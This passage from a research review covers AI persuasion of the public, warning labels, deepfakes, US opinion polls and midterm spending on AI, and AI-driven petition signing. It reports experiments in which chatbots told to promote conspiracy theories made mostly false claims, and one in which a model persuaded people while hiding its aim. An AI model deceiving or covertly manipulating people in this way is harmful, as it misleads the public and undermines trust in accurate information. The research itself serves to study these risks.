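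The messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Labeling them as AI-written made no detectable difference: the effect changed by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points. Of the people who saw the label, 95% accepted that an AI was the author, so the result is not explained by people overlooking or disbelieving it. They also judged the message just as accurate, and were just as willing to share it, as people who saw no label.

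The label therefore made people neither more doubtful nor more accurate. Accuracy had little room to improve, though, because the researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages. Calling the AI an expert may also have offset any distrust the label caused. But older participants moved about 3 points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human. Gallegos and colleagues caution that their results reflect attitudes to AI in 2024.

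Only one of the policies in this experiment, on the liability of social media companies, had anything to do with AI's own interests. The label might do more harm to a message about AI regulation, because readers could suspect the AI of arguing for its maker. But they could not learn from the label who had paid for the message, since a safety group and an AI company could use the same model.

### Warnings about bias and persuasion

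A warning can have more effect if it gives people a reason to distrust the AI. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that academic economists generally reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT was trained on data skewed toward sources on the opposing party's side. The strongest version of this warning also showed OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

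Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. If the economists are right, the warning left people less accurate than they would have been without it.

Instead of ignoring the chatbot, people who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more, which fits Tomaino's explanation of why people usually resist AI so little. The warning also had small effects beyond the conversation, lowering general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD and support for politicians using AI to gather information about policy by 0.24 SD. This is a case of erosion, because an accusation of bias protected a false belief and made people somewhat more suspicious of AI in general.

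Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that language models can sound confident when they are wrong and may emphasize one side of an issue, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. The warning did not mention political parties. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with participants, and in the other, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions.

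The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. Combining the results in points instead of percentages gave a reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Some participants also learned which position the AI would argue for, but this more specific warning worked no better than the general one.

General trust in AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The data are also compatible with a fall of 2.4 points. If the answers had a standard deviation (SD) of 25, that would be nearly 0.1 SD, about the same as the loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison found. So it is unclear whether the milder warning does less damage to trust.

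Orchinik and Rand also did not test whether their warning made people more accurate. The political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so resisting the AI was neither right nor wrong. The researchers say future studies should check whether the warning also blocks helpful persuasion.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an honest chatbot moves people 12 points toward the truth and a misleading one moves them 12 points away from it, roughly as in the first experiments by Costello and colleagues. If nine chatbots in ten are honest (an invented figure), the average effect without a warning is:

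0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 12 = 9.6 points toward the truth

A warning that halves the influence of every chatbot reduces the average user's movement toward the truth from 9.6 points to 4.8, so people end up less accurate than they would without it. If only three chatbots in ten are honest, the average user moves 4.8 points away from the truth without the warning and 2.4 points with it. A warning that makes people equally doubtful of every chatbot helps only when most of the persuasion they meet is misleading.

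In a dispute over an AI law, the two sides would disagree about which chatbots are misleading. Opponents of the law could tell voters that a chatbot is biased even if it describes safety incidents accurately, and the experiment with ChatGPT suggests that some voters would then resist true information. Supporters could say the same about a chatbot that accurately describes the law's costs.

### Teaching discernment or constraining the AI

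People would gain more from a defense that helped them reject only the bad arguments. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise of about 15 minutes in which participants played the role of a language model in training. Afterward they were less susceptible to AI persuasion, and the paper reports that they did not simply reject whatever the AI said. It still describes helping people distinguish malicious from beneficial persuasion as an open problem. Corrections from an AI may not teach this skill either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not give them a lasting ability to recognize it.

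Costello and colleagues got a clearer gain in accuracy by changing the AI instead of warning its users. In their third experiment, with 818 people, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against conspiracy theories, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts.

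In the fourth experiment, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories. It mostly argued against them, without any instruction to be truthful, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Under the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Between 41% (Claude) and 89% (Gemini) of their supporting claims were false, compared with 4% for GPT-5.2.

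Instructing a model to be truthful helps people who have never read a warning, but it depends on the company that builds the model. It also cannot stop an AI from misleading people with carefully chosen facts, which is probably how GPT-4o still raised belief in some conspiracy theories when told to be truthful. The instruction would also do little about forecasts of AI risk, which no one can check yet.

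### Warnings about fake videos

Deepfakes are realistic AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never said or did. Experiments with deepfakes better test whether warnings damage trust in honest evidence, because researchers can also show people a real video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made two versions of a video in which a fictional local official admits to taking a bribe, one with an actor as the official and one in which software had swapped the actor's face for someone else's. Some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that this video was one. The figures below are the shares of participants who thought the official was guilty because of what they saw.

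| Warning before the video | Fake video | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 90% |
| General | 63% | 82% |
| Specific | 47% | 66% |

The figure was 10% among people who watched a version with the confession obscured by noise. Nearly half of those who saw the fake video therefore still relied on it after reading that it was fake. Some of them did not believe the warning, but among people who saw the fake video with either warning and agreed that it was fake, 45% still used it to conclude that the official was guilty. The official was fictional, so some participants may have treated even a fake confession as part of the story.

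The general warning made people less sure of the official's guilt even when the video was real, although it did not make them more likely to call it a deepfake. This supports the erosion argument, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings for this reason. In the table, the warning reduced reliance on the fake video more than on the real one, which would mean that people had become somewhat more discerning. But the researchers found no reliable difference between the two effects, and each group had only about 40 people.

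The bottom right of the table is relevant to the liar's dividend that Chesney and Citron described. When the researchers falsely labeled the real video a deepfake, the share of participants who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%. An AI company that dismissed a genuine recording of its executives could hope for a similar benefit, though most participants still relied on the video. The company might benefit less, because participants thought the false label came from the social media platform, which had less obvious reason to lie than the company would.

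A larger study confirmed that specific warnings only partly work. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 British participants, some of whom watched a deepfake of a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video was probably fake made viewers less likely to blame the politician, but they still blamed him more than people who had not seen the video. The researchers also review earlier studies and conclude that general warnings do little to help people detect deepfakes and often reduce trust in all content.

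Corrections may work better when they explain what is false. Spearing and colleagues describe an experiment in which a warning that AI makes errors did not, on its own, reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Adding a later correction eliminated that influence. The detailed rebuttals in the conspiracy experiments were also very effective. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), homemade deepfakes of political scandals gave some people false memories, but a follow-up study with 300 people found no lasting effects after the researchers explained the deception.

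However, Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to a politician's reputation. A false accusation against an AI researcher or regulator might likewise keep hurting their reputation after a correction.

### Trust in news, government and experts

News organizations can lose trust when readers think AI made their content, even if it did not. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a real photograph or a similar AI-generated image. The type of image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But many readers mistook the real photograph for an AI image, and the researchers found that believing an image was AI-made lowered demand for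 the newsletter and the outlet's perceived quality by about 10 percentage points. They could not assign these beliefs at random, so some readers may have suspected the photograph because they already disliked the outlet.

Disclosing the use of AI can also reduce trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust and subscriptions. Both kinds of disclosure made readers check sources more often, a useful adaptation. The sample is very small, however.

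A field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tested whether such doubt could make people rely more on a trusted outlet. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, randomly gave 17,199 readers one of two quizzes in early 2025. In one, readers tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got 28% of the answers right. In the other, they had to say where news photographs came from and got 88% right.

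The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 SD and slightly lowered trust in every outlet and platform the survey asked about. Average trust fell by 0.05 SD. Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by only about 0.02 points from an average of 2.91 out of 3. Yet over the next three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the other group. After five months, about a third fewer of them had canceled their subscriptions.

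Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and AI makes every source less reliable. If a good newspaper can limit this loss better than its rivals, it becomes relatively more valuable, even though readers trust it less than before. The result combines the two predictions, since readers lost trust but also adapted their behavior.

The gain in subscriptions was small in absolute terms. Among the about 6,200 subscribers the researchers could follow, the two halves differed by just over one percentage point, or about 35 people. The extra visits came from frequent readers, and light readers did not visit more. The quiz therefore gave people who already relied on a good newspaper a reason to use it more, but there is no sign that it brought in others. A person with no trusted source on AI risk might only end up with more doubt.

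There is much less direct evidence about trust in government and experts. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that an AI that promoted one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others it had not discussed, while an AI that argued against a theory lowered belief in others. Since many conspiracy theories accuse officials of secret wrongdoing, one misleading conversation could plausibly lower trust in government more generally, but the researchers did not ask about that.

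Official sources can still settle some questions quickly. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and stock futures briefly fell. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* recounts that officials soon confirmed there had been no explosion. A rumor that a company had lost control of an AI model would be harder to settle, because the company might be the only one able to check.

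### Effects over minutes and years

The arguments about erosion and adaptation concern the effects of living with AI persuasion for years. The tests of labels, bias warnings, literacy warnings and deepfake warnings each took place in a single session, as did the corrections in the conspiracy experiments. Only the newspaper experiment tracked people's behavior for months, and its subscription result is the best evidence for lasting adaptation. Its evidence of erosion came from a questionnaire that readers answered right after the quiz. In February 2026, a survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found that the quiz had no detectable effect on concern about misinformation or on trust. Because the sample was different, it is unclear whether the original effect had faded or the new readers responded differently from the start.

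The long-term effect on trust depends heavily on how quickly each drop fades. Suppose that people get a reminder like the AI quiz once a month and that each one lowers trust by 0.05 SD. If nothing fades, trust will have fallen by a full SD after 20 months, which would be a serious loss. If half of the accumulated loss disappears each month, the total will never exceed 0.1 SD, which would be hard to notice. A study that surveys people only once cannot distinguish between these outcomes.

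Repetition could also weaken the defenses, so a warning that halves persuasion the first time someone reads it may do little once it has appeared above every chatbot conversation for a year. But people who use AI a lot may learn its weaknesses without any warning. Across the four conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users changed their minds less than others, whichever side the AI argued, while people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. This is only weak evidence that experience protects frequent users, because they may have differed from other people before they started using AI.

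*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* describes a larger trial with about 150,000 subscribers of a German news outlet, some of whom receive an article and a quiz on how to spot deepfake videos. A trial of that size could measure small changes in behavior precisely. But it covers only subscribers, so it cannot show how AI-made falsehoods affect people who trust no outlet enough to pay for it.

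## Surveys, campaign spending and votes on AI

Experiments measure how one message changes opinion, while polls and elections show where opinion stands after years of news, advertising and personal experience. By late 2026, far more Americans were worried about AI than excited about it, and large majorities wanted safety rules. In that year's midterm elections, super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, put more than $70 million into congressional races on behalf of the AI industry or its critics. The elections offer a rough test of how money affects AI politics, though neither the polls nor the election results measure persuasion by AI.

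### Concern about AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited their participants at random. It leaves out opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample asked the same question.

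All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the wording changed both the size of the gap and the share of positive answers. Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited," which 37% of Americans chose in June 2026, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In March, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, with no middle answer, and 55% said harm and 34% said good.

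Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports that the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. By August 2023 it had risen to 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since. The chatbots that outperformed skilled human persuaders in experiments came later, so they cannot have caused the rise.

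Chatbot use grew a great deal after that, but the overall figure did not clearly change. This is weak evidence that chatbots have not pushed the public strongly in one direction. However, they could have reassured some people and alarmed others, or other influences could have offset their effect.

Some opinions have shifted even though the total has held steady. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that concern among young adults has kept rising. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also reports pessimism about jobs in a survey of 37 countries, along with a mixture of concern and excitement about AI in general.

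Worry about extinction is common, but how common depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned when asked in September, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still give either answer, because the question is only about what could potentially happen. In the mid-2026 poll that Jain describes, 27% thought extinction likely. Quinnipiac also found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

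Concern about AI ending humanity has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the exact levels are less reliable, but there is no obvious reason the panel's bias would have changed for only one group.

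One possible reason is that people began to judge AI partly by what they thought of the Republican administration that took charge of AI policy in 2025. If so, opinions about AI risk could become harder to change, as opinions of presidential candidates were in the chatbot experiments.

### Support for safety measures

More Americans support AI safety rules than hold any single belief about the danger. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. Two-thirds want more regulation of AI and 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025 and stood at 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans.

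In a September poll by AP-NORC, a polling center at the University of Chicago, 64% of adults also said AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government.

A pause has much less support. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

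Poll questions like these are easy to agree with because they mention few drawbacks. In a December 2025 survey in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg showed participants pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war, and asked them to choose one from each pair. Each proposal favored either safety or innovation, gave authority to either government or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

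Participants chose proposals that favored safety about 56% of the time and those that favored innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were each about a quarter as strong. Americans were among those who most preferred safety, while in China the difference could have been due to chance. These percentages do not show how many people prefer safety, because the proposals' other features also affected each choice. But they suggest that support for safety is less one-sided when people have to weigh it against innovation, as they would if a well-funded opponent kept reminding them of the tradeoff.

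### Trust in companies, government and experts

Trust in AI companies is low. In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). The overall figure was the same in 2024, but since then it had fallen from 60% to 53% among Republicans and risen from 59% to 65% among Democrats. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. The higher figure could mean that trust fell during the year, or that people trust the leaders less than the companies.

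Confidence in the government is even lower than confidence in the companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

These figures complicate the link that Bullock and colleagues found in 2023 data between trust in government and support for regulation. By 2026, Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI but were more likely to want regulation. Comparing parties does not show what individuals think, and the questions differed. Still, people may want stricter laws because they lack confidence in the officials now in charge.

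Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts from outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, respondents trusted experts more than chatbots on most topics, but trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media. Those experts were specialists in subjects such as health and climate change, so the result does not show how much people would believe AI researchers about extinction.

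### People who use AI

Using AI does not seem to make people relaxed about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from 33% in 2024, while Pew's measure of concern hardly changed. Adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Navigator Research reports that even the heaviest users want more regulation.

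Many people seem to judge how useful chatbots are to them separately from how AI affects society. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. About half of adults used chatbots, so roughly six in ten users found them helpful in this way. People were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves.

The British survey, in which most respondents were both enthusiastic and worried about chatbots, fits this pattern. But 93% of respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, so the results describe chatbot users better than the British public as a whole. Respondents also came from Prolific, and most rated their digital skills highly.

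None of this shows how using AI affects someone's opinion. Young people use chatbots more, but they also have more of their working lives ahead of them and may worry more about jobs. A fairer test would compare users and non-users of the same age, or track people's opinions as they start using AI.

In the AP-NORC poll, 21% of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% to help decide whom to vote for. People ask for voting advice in only a very small share of Claude conversations, but this is compatible with the poll because a voter needs to ask only once. A slant in a popular chatbot's answers could therefore reach many voters shortly before an election, even if very little of its use is political.

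### What the super PACs spent

Two networks of super PACs did most of the campaign spending on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has backing from people at Anthropic. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) describes a third camp that she calls AI populists. Its groups draw support from tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and try to make the industry's money a liability for candidates who benefit from it.

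Published totals for campaign spending differ. Gage uses a tracker run by the news site Transformer. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) cites Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analyzed federal filings shortly before the general election.

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
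|---|---|---|
| Gage | AI-focused super PACs, as of November 6 | $72.3 million |
| Stan | AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | $50.7 million |

Sledge's figure is lower because it leaves out the general election and the smaller groups. The other two figures probably differ because their trackers include different groups or add late reports at different speeds. Counts for a single race can also differ. In South Carolina's Senate race, Leading the Future's network spent $3.2 million according to the federal records in Transformer's tracker, but $4.8 million according to press reports.

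Leading the Future began with about $100 million in announced backing and ended with just over $20 million, but Transformer's tracker attributes only $27.9 million in spending to the industry side. Part of the gap may be money that donors promised but didn't pay. The tracker also leaves out salaries and state races, because it counts only spending for or against federal candidates.

By this count, the industry's opponents spent $44.4 million, more than the industry did. Much of their money also came from people in the AI business. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, though Sledge notes that the company barred its donations from being spent on elections.

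### The Bores primary and the general election

The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million, about 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

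Bores came second, although the side backing him spent nearly twice as much as the other. The industry did not gain an ally, however, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The attacks may have caused Bores's defeat, or he may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. One race is not enough to tell which.

After that, the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats that its favored candidates would probably have won anyway. It entered three competitive races and lost them all. The largest was in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Darline Graham, a Republican she called "Data Center Darline." *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise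 reports that groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn spending into victories.

The results follow party more closely than money or views on AI. Excluding the industry's safe seats, Gage names 16 general-election candidates whom either side supported. All five Democrats won, and ten of the 11 Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by the industry's group, Leading the Future, beat the Republican backed by Public First. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, and a strong year for one party can easily hide the effect of a few million dollars.

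The populist groups seem to have done best, since Gage reports that all 11 of their targets lost. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him, so the targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so the national swing against Republicans does not explain his defeat. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the spending from that of the swing.

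Counting wins would be a poor test of persuasion even in an ordinary year. Groups choose where to spend, and they tend to favor close races or safe ones, which the favorite would win anyway. A losing campaign may also have gained votes. Chen and colleagues calculated that YouTube advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter. At that rate, $4.8 million would gain 48,000 votes, so Graham might have lost by more without the money.

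Most of the advertisements did not mention AI. The groups behind them used whatever issues worked to elect friendly politicians, and names such as "American Mission" and "Jobs and Democracy" gave voters little idea of their purpose. The groups' failures therefore do not show that voters heard the industry's case about AI and rejected it.

### Votes on data centers

Voters had a more direct say on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. In November, they voted on 41 local measures about data centers in ten states. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centers and other developments.

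Opposition to data centers crossed party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which most voters, including most Republicans, opposed a data center in their own community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines against data centers.

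Most voters had a view on AI, but very few put it first. Estimates of how many voters considered AI important to their vote range from 1% to more than half. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Mills quotes Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, whose firm found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote. Much of the difference comes from the questions, since a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the main reason. Jain's poll falls between the two, with 6% putting AI among their top two issues.

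The votes were on data centers, not on AI risk. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and someone can vote against a data center for those reasons while thinking talk of extinction absurd. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year. Wider unease about AI probably contributed too. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thinks it influenced how people saw the data centers. This fits the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, in which reading about AI's pollution also made people more pessimistic about its effect on humanity.

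### Money against experience

The data-center votes suggest that campaign spending has limited effect on opinions that people can check against their own experience. Residents who see advertisements promising jobs, for example, can also look at their electricity bills. In Buchanan's focus groups, explaining that data centers support navigation apps and Netflix did little to win people over, because those services already worked well enough for them.

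The trackers cover congressional races, so they do not show how much the industry spent on the local measures or whether it outspent its opponents. Activists may also have pushed for votes mainly where they expected to win. Many people who oppose data centers have never lived near one. Their opinions come partly from news, neighbors and campaigns, so ordinary persuasion may have helped create the opposition.

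Visible industry money may even have hurt the candidates it was meant to help. Andrews used data centers as a nickname for her opponent, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Three-quarters of the public distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a candidate has reason to worry about being associated with them. A chatbot that did not reveal who paid for it would avoid this problem until its funder became known.

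Beliefs about catastrophic risk are probably easier to change than opinions about data centers, because people can't check them against their bills or water supply. The midterms did not test this, since the super PACs spent little on arguing about catastrophic risk. A campaign could test it by running advertisements about AI risk in randomly chosen districts, then polling people there and in the remaining districts. If the campaign offered conversations with a chatbot instead of advertisements in a third group of districts, the poll would also show whether AI persuasion works better than advertising for the same money.

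## Petitions, public comments and the use of AI by advocates

Between elections, people try to influence officials through petitions, letters, public consultations and meetings. AI can now write these letters and persuade people to sign petitions. In two British experiments, conversations with AI lasting about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 13 and 20 percentage points, mostly by getting people who already agreed with it to sign. The documented cases of fake or altered messages concern internet rules, vaping and a media merger, so they are only indirect evidence about advocacy on AI risk.

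### What officials learn from each kind of message

A petition shows how many people will sign their names to a demand. On the British Parliament's petition site, the government responds to petitions that get 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating those that get 100,000. A letter takes more effort than a signature, so it is better evidence of how strongly the sender feels. In a consultation, a government department publishes a proposal and invites comments before it decides. The comments can show what people want and point out problems the department has overlooked. A meeting takes the most effort and lets the official ask questions.

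AI writing tools mainly weaken letters and comments as evidence of public concern, as in the earlier example of the legislator's mail. Signing a petition never required writing, so persuasive chatbots affect petitions more than writing tools do. Meetings are the hardest to fake, although AI can help recruit and prepare attendees.

Better writing may do little to help a petition succeed. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied a website that gave its users an AI writing tool. Raters scored 417 petitions from before and after the tool was introduced, and the average persuasiveness score rose from 2.46 to 3.12. The petitions' outcomes, however, did not change. This may be because petitions compete for the same limited attention, so they gain little if they all improve together.

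Petitions about AI policy can also attract little attention. In *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body* (2025), D'Sa petitioned for the institute to get legal authority to evaluate AI models before their release in Britain. The petition closed after six months with 39 signatures.

### Conversations that led to signatures

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure stated opinions, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured whether 14,779 British adults signed real petitions. The researchers, several of them from the AI Security Institute, assigned each participant one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, child poverty and the voting system. The treatment group talked with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The control group talked with a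 model about a neutral topic, such as recycling. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive the organization's emails.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share rose from about 21% to about 40%, which matches the second experiment. The two experiments used different instructions and partly different models and petitions, so the larger effect does not show that newer models are better at persuading people to sign.

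Signing rose mainly among people who already supported the petition, while attitudes changed mainly among people who did not. If a petition gets twice as many signatures because chatbots prompted people who already agreed, the extra signatures are sincere, but they don't give officials evidence that support has grown. They are also weaker evidence of strong feeling, because these people had not cared enough to sign unprompted.

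The instructions that changed opinions most were not the best at getting signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Having it help people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting it combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7. In both experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no association between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. With only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have detected only a fairly strong association. Even so, the earlier finding that AI persuades by supplying many facts may not apply to political action.

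None of the petitions concerned catastrophic AI risk, though one opposed facial recognition. The results were fairly consistent across topics, and if they also hold for AI risk, chatbots could help AI safety campaigns a great deal. Most Americans support independent safety standards for AI, but few make AI a priority when they vote, so many supporters have not yet acted.

The researchers warn that such conversations may be hard to arrange on a large scale outside a paid survey. Chen and colleagues' advertising experiment gives a rough idea of the cost. They paid between $2.64 and $3.68 for each conversation with someone who came from a Meta advertisement. If each conversation raised the chance of a signature by 19.7 percentage points, then:

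cost per extra signature = cost per conversation ÷ increase in signing = $13 to $19

An extra 10,000 signatures would cost about $130,000 to $190,000. The cost could be higher, because people who arrive from an advertisement seem to engage less than paid participants. It could be much lower if the campaign emailed a link to the chatbot to its existing supporters, who are also the people most likely to sign.

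### Fake comments with and without language models

Advocates flooded a public consultation with comments in 2017 without needing a language model. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, had asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe the result in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The commission received 21.7 million comments. A campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million, and one college student who supported net neutrality produced another 7 million with a script. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38%, which made the manipulation easy to detect.

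New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that the broadband industry was behind the fake comments for repeal. Three marketing firms later paid $615,000, according to Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine To Companies* (2023), but the attorney general did not name the internet providers that had hired them. The commission repealed the rules, but it had proposed doing so before the comments arrived, so the repeal does not show that they worked.

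Fake responses can greatly distort the apparent balance of opinion in a public consultation. In 2023, the British health department received 118,756 responses to a consultation on smoking and youth vaping, and judged that 90,835 of them (76%) came from bots, according to a study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore described in the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Nearly all the suspect responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that opposition to the restrictions would have been 81% if the department had counted every response. Among the responses it considered valid, 80% were in favor.

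Maani and Gilmore do not say what technology produced the responses, which *The Guardian* attributed to AI bots. None contained written text, so a simple script could have produced them. The department noticed that the answers did not follow the path a person would take through the form, and that many identical responses arrived in quick succession from a few internet addresses. It removed them, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead. The department refused to release the technical data, so the researchers could not check its count or identify the sender.

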